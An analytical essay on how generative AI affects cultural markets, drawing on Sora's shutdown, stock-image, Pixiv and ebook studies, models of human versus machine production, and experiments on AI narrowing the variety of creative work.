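OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025. People used it to make short videos from text prompts, often featuring themselves, and to watch other people's. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Its user numbers peaked at around one million and dropped to about 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app.

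Meta launched Vibes, a similar feed inside its Meta AI app, in the same month as Sora. Journalist Rani Molla, citing internal data that Business Insider obtained, reports that Vibes had 2 million daily users, compared with Similarweb's estimate of about 673,000 for Sora in November 2025. Meta had 3.5 billion daily users across its main apps, so roughly one in 1,750 used Vibes. Threads, another app that Meta promotes to Facebook and Instagram users, had a much larger audience of more than 150 million.

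In February 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico and spoke of "strong early traction". *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) points out that Meta gave no user numbers. Meta did say that the amount of content people generated in its AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* objects that an increase was almost inevitable because Vibes had only existed since September. The figure also doesn't measure how much of that content anyone watched.

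Accounts differ on why Sora ended. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company lacked computing power and had to set priorities. *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (Jacobs, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said the app had left other research teams with less capacity. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* describes the loss of users as probably decisive, but also lists other pressures, including copyright complaints, cheaper Chinese rivals and OpenAI's turn towards business customers. Disney had agreed to invest a billion dollars and license more than 200 characters, but the deal ended with the app and no money changed hands.

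Most of these explanations are compatible. A shortage of computing power explains why OpenAI had to cut something, and a shrinking audience explains why it chose Sora. A source told the Journal that the app was losing about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 a day for each of its 500,000 remaining users. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a much higher Forbes estimate, $15 million a day, for the cost of making the videos. By either estimate, OpenAI was paying heavily for videos, which conventional video apps get free from users who film at their own expense. Kuaishou's generated advertisements avoid this problem because advertisers pay and one video can serve everyone with similar predicted tastes.

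The cost of generation may fall, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI intended to bring Sora back. That fits Friar's explanation better than the view that nobody wanted the product.

### The same clips in ordinary feeds

The number of people using AI-only apps understates the audience for AI video, because people also see the clips elsewhere. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* calls Sora a major source of AI-generated material on social media, and many creators say they built audiences there with its clips. Meta lets people post Vibes videos to Instagram and Facebook, and says many users send them directly to friends.

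Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), a piece of investor research, attributes the failure mainly to OpenAI's lack of a large video-sharing network. People mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which had 3 billion and 2 billion monthly users. OpenAI's rivals in video generation had networks of their own. ByteDance owns TikTok, Google owns YouTube and Kuaishou has its own apps, and all three can train their generators on the videos there and on records of how people responded.

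If Sacra is right, Sora's failure is weak evidence that people reject machine-made video and better evidence that they don't want a separate place for it. In an ordinary feed, an AI clip appears between clips that people filmed, and a viewer can enjoy it, skip it or not notice that AI made it. Its audience depends on how the platform ranks it and on whether people share it, as the Korean ballad's did.

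### Scarce attention and who fills it

The demand-side argument is roughly right about the effect of volume. Uploads of AI tracks to Deezer grew ninefold, yet genuine plays of those tracks still made up well under 1% of the total. Sora and Vibes offered an endless supply of new video to people who already had more than they could watch, and many came once out of curiosity. These results match the worked example of a recommender's pool, in which extra volume added little.

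The argument fits less well when people cannot tell that a machine made the material. People seek out or avoid a conspiracy theory because of what it claims, but few want a song because a machine made it, and many cannot tell when one did. They want a song they like, or something quiet to work to, and a generated track may serve them as well as a human one. People's attention limits how many hours they listen, but a service can fill the same hours with different tracks. Spotify did this with its Perfect Fit Content programme, using music that people wrote to order.

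Deezer's 1–3% share therefore reflects its policy as much as its listeners' tastes. Another service with the same uploads could license generated tracks cheaply, put them in its playlists for sleep and study, and leave them unlabelled. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument gives no reason to expect that listeners would prevent this. They also wrote in 2023 that language models had no direct information about individual users and so could not really personalise their output. Kuaishou's system has since removed that obstacle, though the gain so far has been modest.

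Lanternier told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like just as they would any other, but with "much less attachment to AI artists". This makes it harder to build a career with an artificial singer, as the Korean ballad's single advance vote on *Inkigayo* also suggests. It may help a streaming service, however, because listeners with little attachment to a singer have little reason to follow that singer to a competitor, or to complain when the service substitutes another track.

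## Does machine production push human makers out?

A platform that only ranks works can move income and attention from some makers to others, and even lead many to give up, but it still needs people to make the works. If generative AI displaces makers further than ranking does, the number of human makers should shrink while the supply of works grows.

Whether machine production pushes human makers out depends partly on who counts as a maker. People who prompt a generator and sell the result count too, as the duo behind the Korean ballad did. A market can therefore lose people who work without AI and still gain makers overall. Makers can also stay in the market but earn less.

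### Pictures

In December 2022, one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. For legal reasons, it did not allow AI-generated images that feature real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses the branded markets as a control group. It subtracts the change in those markets after the announcement from the change in the other markets, to remove the effect of anything that changed both equally. The study covers 1,841 markets, each defined by a search keyword such as "tennis ball", with about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so AI images could not compete on price.

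The most recent estimates come from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk on this research. In the table, 100 is the level expected if the marketplace had never admitted AI.

| | All | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | 236 | 85 |
| Active artists | 147 | 71 |
| Sales | 182 | 72 |

More people were selling images than before, but more than a quarter of the artists working without AI had left. Output without AI fell by only 15%, so either the artists who left had produced little or those who stayed produced more. Buyers bought far more images at the same price. Measured quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among images made without AI, but the measure is a model's forecast of whether an image will sell. The model was trained on images made before the change, so it gives higher scores to images that resemble what used to sell. The number of images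 grew faster than sales, so the average image sold about a quarter less often. That hurts artists, who receive a third of the net price each time somebody licenses their work and nothing otherwise.

Some of the missing artists may not have left the market. A photographer who switched entirely to AI would presumably count as a loss, and an artist who moved into branded markets would increase the number of artists in the control group and so exaggerate the fall elsewhere. In an earlier version from 2025, Goldberg and Lam estimated that sales grew 39%, less than half the current figure, though their estimate for the loss of artists working without AI was similar, at 23%.

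In the 2025 paper, artists working without AI lost less ground in pictures of people, which need a signed release from the person shown. That release is harder to get for a generated likeness, so the legal requirement seems to have protected photographers. AI took over almost all of the small niche markets. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Goldberg and Lam still oppose a ban because buyers and the market gained.

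*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, excluding those who used AI as a main tool. It compares these groups because AI spread more in illustration than in comics. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI, a paid writing tool, released an image generator that was unusually good at anime and manga styles. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, because the generator could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel.

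Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among creators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions. The fall was disproportionately large among the most productive 1%. Illustrations also drew fewer bookmarks each, and illustrators who mainly drew characters from franchises that AI users had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut back more than others. This suggests that competition caused much of the fall, since general resentment of AI would probably not have affected illustrators of those franchises so much more than others. But illustrators may have posted less often without quitting. The most exposed 15% adapted by avoiding the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and drawing from more franchises.

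Fewer than 0.5% of the creators already on Pixiv adopted AI, so most of the people posting AI images there were probably newcomers or people who had not posted art before.

### Books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied the roughly ten million ebooks that Amazon listed between 2020 and 2025. The number of new titles per month rose from about 100,000 to over 300,000. They ran 1,000-word previews of some 48,000 books through an AI detector, and the share flagged as containing AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025. After adjusting for category and date, the AI books attracted about 61% fewer reader ratings than the others.

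Much of that gap comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of the recent books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained.

To look for displacement, the researchers followed authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022, using every release in eight smaller categories such as economics and alternative history. After adjusting for how output changes over a career, they found that these authors released more books from 2024 onwards than before. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a later version of the paper, adds that their non-AI output stayed stable. On this evidence, AI had not pushed established authors out by the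 end of 2025.

Readers gained a little from the AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that these books made the 2025 releases about 7% more valuable to readers than the books without AI would have been alone, even though releases had tripled. The gain ranged from 3% to 10% under other assumptions about how readily readers swap one book for another. In the later version, they describe the gain only as modest. Their model does not account for the time readers spend looking through a longer list, so even this estimate may be too high. The influx did not measurably improve the best 200 new books in each category and month.

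In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily sales data, which Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, mostly sold on Amazon, through an AI-text detector and matched the results to a sales panel kept by one of the five biggest publishers. Books with more than 25% AI text made up a fifth of the sample and earned 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to roughly 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

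In the study's main comparison, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This overstates the dilution because the study included only books published since January 2023, so its catalogue began almost empty. Even if authors had not started publishing faster, the catalogue would have grown thirteenfold by early 2026, and its older titles would have sold less and less.

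A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days. Revenue per selling title was lower for 2025 books than for 2023 books in six of eight genres, and in seven among books with no AI text. The exception was fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35%, and which AI had reached latest and least. This pattern is consistent with competition from AI but does not prove it, because genres differ in other ways and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell. Copyright disputes also give publishers a stake in such results, though nothing suggests that the sales figures are wrong.

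The two studies are compatible, since authors can go on publishing while each new book earns less. Some may write more books to make up the difference, though neither study tests this. Writers may also respond slowly. Someone who has spent years building a series will probably not drop it after one poor launch, so stable output up to 2025 is weak evidence about output in 2030.

### New makers against lost ones

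The total number of active artists on the stock marketplace rose by 47%, and new authors supplied much of the growth on Amazon. Both results contradict the prediction that fewer people will publish anything. The narrower prediction that fewer people will make things by hand holds for stock images and has some support on Pixiv, but not yet for books.

Giving newcomers access is a benefit, but they do not replace the lost makers one for one. Reimers and Waldfogel quote a company that promises a finished, "human-level" book in under 30 minutes. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite reports that one author released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 of each. Of 385 authors who kept publishing books with substantial AI text, 287 published more per month after starting to use AI. Such authors still choose premises and decide what to publish,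 but each work contains less of anyone's judgement. The disempowerment thesis concerns how much influence people have over culture, which could fall even as the number of people with seller accounts rises.

Earnings have declined for some makers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% of about 300 Japanese visual creators surveyed by the Nikkei newspaper and a freelancers' association said generative AI had cut their income in the past year, most often because companies ordered less work. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12% of respondents to a Freelance League of Japan survey had lost income, including 2.7% who lost more than half. Some said that clients now demanded AI tools, shorter deadlines and lower fees. Freelancers' organisations helped run both surveys, and people who have lost work may be more likely to answer.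 Still, these are reports of losses that have already happened. They deserve more weight than the projections of future losses that creators' organisations publish, often while campaigning for payment from AI companies.

None of these field studies covers music. Musicians who earn from concerts may be safer than illustrators who depend on commissions, and composers of background music may be less safe.

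### A choice between hand, machine and leaving

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, sets out a model of why some makers keep working by hand. It concerns works on a single subject, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, which still vary in breed, pose and setting. Every maker and every viewer prefers one variety. A maker can produce at most one work, in one of three ways:

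- by hand, which costs c and yields the variety the maker prefers
- with a generator, which costs nothing and yields a random variety, some much more often than others
- not at all, by leaving the platform

A work's revenue to its maker is

V = (1 − γ) · (p/q)^α,

where p is the share of viewers who want that variety, q is the share of works that supply it, γ is the platform's cut, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises revenue. Makers decide without seeing one another's choices. The mix settles when nobody could do better by switching.

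Suppose there are only two varieties, common poses and rare ones, and half the viewers and half the makers prefer each. Suppose also that α is 0.5, the platform takes 40%, and working by hand costs 0.2. Without a generator, everyone works by hand, each picture brings in 0.6, and each maker keeps 0.4 after costs. Now suppose everyone gets a free generator that produces a common pose nine times out of ten.

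The makers of common poses all switch to the generator because it does their work for free. If the makers who prefer rare poses switched too, only a tenth of the pictures would show rare poses, and each of those would earn 1.34. Hand work would then be profitable, so some makers would return to it, lowering the revenue from each rare picture. The mix settles when about half the makers who prefer rare poses work by hand. A rare picture then earns 0.74, or 0.54 after the cost of making it by hand, which is what the generator's pictures earn on average.

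Hand work survives only where a picture can earn at least c more than the average machine-made one. Changing the example shows how fragile that is:

| Generator's share of common poses | Cost of hand work | Makers working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 60% | 0.2 | none |

A generator eliminates hand work altogether when its output comes close to what viewers want. A niche protects human makers only while generators don't serve it, and on the stock marketplace AI took over most completely in the niches.

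The model cannot represent the losses that illustrators complain about. Once a free generator exists, makers never gain by leaving, because a random draw from it always earns something, so they change tools instead. In the first version of the example, every maker ends up better off, with 0.54 instead of 0.4, while the platform's revenue falls by about 1.5%. This happens because the set of makers is fixed and each produces one picture, so no newcomer arrives with a thousand pictures. On Pixiv, hardly any established artists switched to AI, and newcomers apparently supplied most of the AI images.

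*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) instead lets works differ in quality. In its model, the market splits into people who leave, people who use AI and people who work by hand, and the middle of the quality range shrinks. This is closer to the stock marketplace, where the weaker artists working without AI seem to have left.

### Paying makers to stay

In Chaimanowong's model, a platform can encourage handmade work without detecting AI by paying a flat bonus to every work whose revenue reaches a set threshold. Works that earn a lot tend to be ones the AI generator undersupplies, so the bonus goes disproportionately to handmade work. The Shutterstock Contributor Fund, which shares out income from licensing images to AI companies, instead pays people in proportion to how much they contributed. Chaimanowong argues that such volume-based payments may tempt people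 to upload AI images in bulk unless the platform can detect them.

In the two-pose example, with hand work costing 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 for works earning at least 0.6 raises the share of makers working by hand from 25% to about 33%. But the platform's revenue grows by only 1%, while the bonuses cost about a tenth of its revenue. This is because the platform must also pay makers who would have worked by hand anyway and machine images that show a rare pose. The bonus can pay for itself under other conditions, for instance if the platform keeps a larger cut and engagement depends mostly on how many works are on offer. A self-interested platform might therefore let hand work shrink a good deal before paying to save it.

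A platform would have a stronger motive to keep human makers if its generator depended on their current work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models such a platform. Each maker chooses how good to make their work and whether to share it with the generator. The quality of the generator's output is proportional to the total quality of the shared work, so it is zero if nobody shares. Visitors come only for the human work, then divide their attention between human and machine works according to quality. The platform keeps the income from machine works, minus a share that it pays to the makers who contributed.

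If the total quality of human work halves and traffic follows its square root, traffic falls by 29%, and so does the platform's income from AI. If every maker leaves, that income disappears. The makers with the biggest audiences are the hardest to persuade to share their work with the generator, because sharing strengthens a competitor to their own work. Suppose the generator can match the total quality of all the work it receives. With ten equal makers, each is willing to share, provided the others do, once the platform pays out more than about 5% of its AI income. A star who supplies half of all the quality is willing only if the platform pays out more than a third.

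In the model, the harm to the platform follows from two assumptions. Evidence from the stock marketplace casts doubt on the first, that buyers come for human work. Total sales there rose while work made without AI declined, so buyers did not come for human work alone. The second assumption, that a generator learns from human work, is sounder, but a trained generator does not get worse when human makers quit. The loss would come later, when the platform needed new material, and might fall on a different company. Each platform therefore has less reason to pay makers now than the model implies.

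Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, examine a further problem that arises when makers use AI themselves. One maker's good work can improve a rival's, because the rival's AI tool learns from it or looks it up, so each maker is tempted to do less and rely on the others. They prove that two standard ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best work or splitting it in proportion to quality, can leave makers with no stable set of choices.

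As a remedy, Ohayon and colleagues propose setting a maximum share of attention for each maker in advance and scaling it by the quality of that maker's own work, whatever rivals do. A stable outcome then always exists, and one such outcome is at least as good for every maker as any other. Finding the best shares is computationally hard, but they give approximate methods. Since few makers will reach their maximum, the platform will have attention left over, which they suggest it could fill with AI-generated material. The rule that keeps people making an effort would therefore also give the platform a regular use for machine-made filler.

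## Does generation narrow culture in a different way from selection?

Counts of makers and works do not measure how varied the works are. A market could keep all its makers and publish more than ever, yet offer less variety if the makers all consulted the same few generators. Generative AI could therefore reduce the variety of works that exist, whereas critics of recommender systems usually warn about lost variety in what people see.

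### Ten styles of music

Suppose a streaming service has ten styles of music, with equally many songs in each. Its recommender gives one style 55% of plays and each of the other nine 5%. A common measure of variety is the effective number of styles, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.325 ≈ 3.1.

Ten equal shares would give exactly 10. People therefore hear about as much variety as they would with three equally popular styles, but the catalogue still holds all ten styles in equal numbers, and the service could bring them back by changing its ranking.

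Suppose the recommender plays every song equally often, but the makers all use one generator, which produces the styles in those same proportions. The supply then has an effective number of 3.1, and the recommender cannot restore the lost variety because it passes on the proportions it receives. If the recommender also favours the common style as strongly as before, that style gets 93% of plays.

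| Supply of songs | Recommender | Effective styles supplied | Effective styles heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Neutral | 10 | 10 |
| Equal | Favours one style | 10 | 3.1 |
| Skewed to that style | Neutral | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Skewed to that style | Favours that style | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Half equal, half skewed | Neutral | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The last row is closer to the present situation, in which machine-made works mostly join human ones. Variety falls to 6.4 by this measure even though no song in the nine rarer styles has disappeared. A service could correct the skewed supply by promoting those styles, since 5% of a million songs is 50,000. But ranking cannot repair the loss once a style has vanished, or once nobody makes good new songs in it. That could happen if the people who made such songs by hand gave up.

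### People writing with AI

The example assumes that makers who use one model produce similar work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known early test of this. In the study, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly assigned third wrote unaided, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI was involved.

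Access to five AI ideas raised stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and by 9.0% for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and for publication. The weakest writers gained most. Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by converting each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculating how near it lay to the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, stories by writers with one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to that average than unaided stories, and those by writers with up to five ideas were 0.72 points closer. These differences are small, but they are roughly a tenth of the range of the unaided stories, which spanned only about eight points.

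People controlled this process at every stage. They chose whether to request an idea, which 88% of those with the option did, and they wrote the stories themselves. The AI influenced where the writers started, and they stayed close to that starting point.

A model can also pull writers towards a culture that is not their own. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, and saved American participants more effort than Indian participants. An average over all the texts could understate this loss, because Indian and American writing might become more alike while each group's writing stayed as varied.

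The kind of training seems to matter too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model (one trained only to predict text), and with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review, reports that essays written with feedback-trained models were less diverse than those written with base models. If so, at least some of the narrowing comes from how companies tune their models.

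### When people have a reason to be different

Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for good or original stories, so participants who wanted to finish quickly may have accepted the model's suggestions more readily than a novelist who hopes to be noticed would. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested the effect of incentives in two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing product pitches for a camera. Half had access to a chatbot and had to use it at least once. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with the other participants, and half for technical quality.

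Most people asked the chatbot for a complete draft, and these drafts were strikingly alike. Many of the short stories began with somebody waking up. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits made the texts much more varied. Among those using AI, the originality bonus increased diversity further, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. Participants offered the bonus kept talking to the chatbot but copied less of its text. Their texts were still less diverse than those of people writing alone, and the technical quality was somewhat lower.

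This weakens the prediction that AI must make writing uniform but does not refute it, because even people paid to be original fell short of the unaided writers. Participants with more experience of AI also relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts, so there is little sign that practice solves the problem.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the stage at which a person took part in writing a story. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains different people handled every stage, and in others AI agents did. Judges found the all-AI stories more creative, but those stories were also more alike. The researchers then put a person into one role in an otherwise automated chain.

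Human planners helped most. Their stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more diverse, and the added diversity survived the later machine stages. Human revisers also increased diversity, but their stories scored lower on creativity. Human writers or reviewers in the middle of the chain made much less difference. People tended to remove or transform parts of the story, while the AI agents kept and elaborated what was there, which may explain why a person's unusual plan survived. The study had only 23 to 29 chains for each arrangement, so the ranking of roles could differ in a larger study.

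The ten-style example therefore exaggerates what happens when people use a model selectively. It may fit better when someone asks for a finished work and publishes it, as some ebook sellers do.

### Models answering alone

Other tests compared human essays with essays written entirely by GPT-4. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much diversity to the whole collection as each GPT-4 essay.

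Makers could perhaps avoid this by using different models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) examined that possibility by giving 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. It measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

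These figures need a better comparison. Two answers to the same question will share a subject and vocabulary even if their ideas differ, so they will be far more similar than unrelated answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggests.

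No one had collected human answers to the same requests either. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people given the same request might well do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small human sample online but abandoned it because they suspected AI had written most of the answers.

They do not dispute that the metaphors were concentrated. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers used the river metaphor, and in the original researchers' data 90.2% did. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, they calculated an effective number of 1.86 metaphors, using an entropy-based formula that gives rare ideas more weight than the one above. The ten-style shares would score about 5.3 by the same formula, so the models' answers to this question were less varied than the hypothetical generator's output. But time was one of the least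 varied of the twelve subjects they tested.

Rewording the prompts helped somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could be due to chance. The models varied their wording much more than their ideas.

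A system designed to look for unusual combinations may do better. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from two small language models trained on the concepts in a large collection of paintings. One model estimates whether concepts plausibly belong in the same picture, and the other estimates how likely they are to occur together in a single artist's work. The sampler favours combinations that score as plausible but unlikely to occur in one artist's work, and other software turns them into pictures.

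The study compared the sampler with 16 art students and with GPT-4o, which chose concepts for the same picture-making software. GPT-4o repeated concepts from its other runs 59% of the time, and 74% when it could choose any concept. The students and the sampler repeated themselves much less, at rates that were statistically indistinguishable from each other. Human judges rated the sampler's pictures about as original as the students' and GPT-4o's slightly lower, though not significantly, so an observer looking at two pictures at a time could easily miss GPT-4o's repetitiveness. The study suggests that generation need not be narrow, although the sampler learned from a mostly Western collection and somebody had to design it to avoid obvious choices.

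### Pictures that describe themselves

The most striking narrowing came from an experiment in which nobody chose anything after the start. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers repeated this 100 times from each of 100 starting sentences, which a search program had picked to be as different from one another as possible. They ran the whole set at seven temperatures, which control how random the descriptions are, for 700 runs in total.

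One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each step more variable but hardly changed where the runs ended up. Runs with 16 pairings of four image generators and four describers also settled on stock motifs. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%.

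The number 12 is less firm than it seems, because the clustering method divides any collection into as many groups as a researcher requests, and Hintze and colleagues chose 12 by a rule of thumb. Some of the groups are also broad, such as sports and action scenes. The 50-word limit forces the loop to discard detail in every round, so only what fits in a short description survives. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that stories also drift towards familiar forms when people retell them from memory in a chain. Hintze and colleagues did not have a chain of people describe and redraw the same pictures, so they cannot tell how much of the drift is specific to machines.

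The study received wide attention in January 2026, partly through *Visual elevator music*, an article by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal (2026). Elgammal points out that the models received no new training during the runs, so a system can lose variety before any company retrains it on its own output. He answers the objection that hardly anyone uses AI this way by calling the loop a diagnostic tool that reveals what the systems preserve when nobody intervenes. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but a poor basis for his conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening", because the experiment included no makers or audiences who could have objected to repeated images such as lighthouses.

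Human choice does not fully prevent narrowing, however. In DarwinTunes, listeners' ratings shaped music over thousands of generations, and the music also settled on familiar harmonies. But those listeners were getting what they had rated highly, while nobody had asked for the lighthouses.

### What narrowing does to later generations

Less variety today could also slow improvement later. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of two ways of using AI. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, like Doshi and Hauser's writers, while people who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the work.

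Their model extends one that Joseph Henrich published in 2004 to explain how skills accumulate. In each generation, every learner copies the most skilled person they can find. If that expert has skill z, the learner's new skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at z − α, where α is the typical copying error, and β sets the spread. Most learners end up less skilled than the expert, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's expert.

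In a group of N people who all learn in the same way, the best skill rises per generation by an average of

β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

The first term is large when results vary widely and when many people are trying, for the same reason that the best of a large pool of songs beats the best of a small one. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the error α and the spread β, and that substitution reduces both by more. With the settings of one of their simulations (α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000), the formula gives these results:

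| Use of AI | Cut in error | Cut in spread | Average shortfall from the expert | Rise in best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 20% | 5% | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Substitution is the best choice for an individual, even though it is the worst for the group. In a mixed population everyone copies the same expert, so substitute users end up closest to that expert on average. People in the model adopt the AI habits of those more skilled than themselves, so substitution spreads until everyone uses it. Progress then slows to half its former rate. In the simulation, a population that adopted substitution was ahead at first, but one that adopted the complement overtook it after 18 generations.

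Separate groups can reverse this outcome. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, one starting without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. When people learned mostly from their own group, the complement group had time to pull ahead, and the others then copied its habits. This happened in one simulation when 85% of contacts were within the group, but other settings required more than 90%. When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitution prevailed. A global platform or a single worldwide chatbot is closer to this last case.

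The formula also implies that the harm grows with the size of the population, as Zhong and colleagues found in their simulations. A large population is more likely to contain a rare outstanding learner, so it loses more when results vary less. If N is a million instead of a thousand, even the complement slows progress slightly, from 6.20 per generation to 6.04.

These results depend on how much AI is assumed to reduce error and spread. Zhong and colleagues chose settings for the group simulation in which complement use could benefit the group in the long run, so the simulation shows that the outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. They acknowledge that Henrich's model has little direct empirical support and that they treat AI as a single system with fixed effects. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning. If progress per generation halved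 but generations came twice as fast, the overall rate of progress would stay the same.

The model represents skill as a single number, which suits toolmaking better than songwriting, since a new style of music is rarely just a better version of the previous one. It is still informative about selection because its learners always find and copy the best person available. Selection is therefore as good as it could be, and progress slows only because the learners' own attempts have become too similar.

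### The same outcome from a different cause

Adorno had already predicted that works would become alike, because songwriters copied hits and agencies refused anything else. Recommender systems can have a similar effect when creators adapt to the ranking, so the prediction that generative AI will narrow the supply of works is not new by itself.

But these explanations apply only when makers are pursuing the same success. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had no publisher, ranking or bonus to chase, and they could not see one another's stories. Their stories became more alike because they drew ideas from the same source. Earlier makers had common sources too, such as songwriting manuals and film schools, but a manual cannot give each reader the opening of a particular story. The older critics had no reason to expect makers to converge without imitation, competition or gatekeepers.

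If generation itself narrows culture, AI-assisted writing should become more uniform even where nobody sells or ranks it, as in wedding speeches and bedtime stories, and abolishing engagement-based ranking should not reverse the change. Curation of human work gives no reason to expect this. The prediction would fail if people's own choices and edits restored the variety of unaided work. The evidence for it so far is moderate and comes mostly from short texts that people wrote once for an experiment. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) objects that such studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. According to Zhong and colleagues, early observational data give some indirect support to the idea that AI reduces variety, but evidence on its long-term effects may still be needed.

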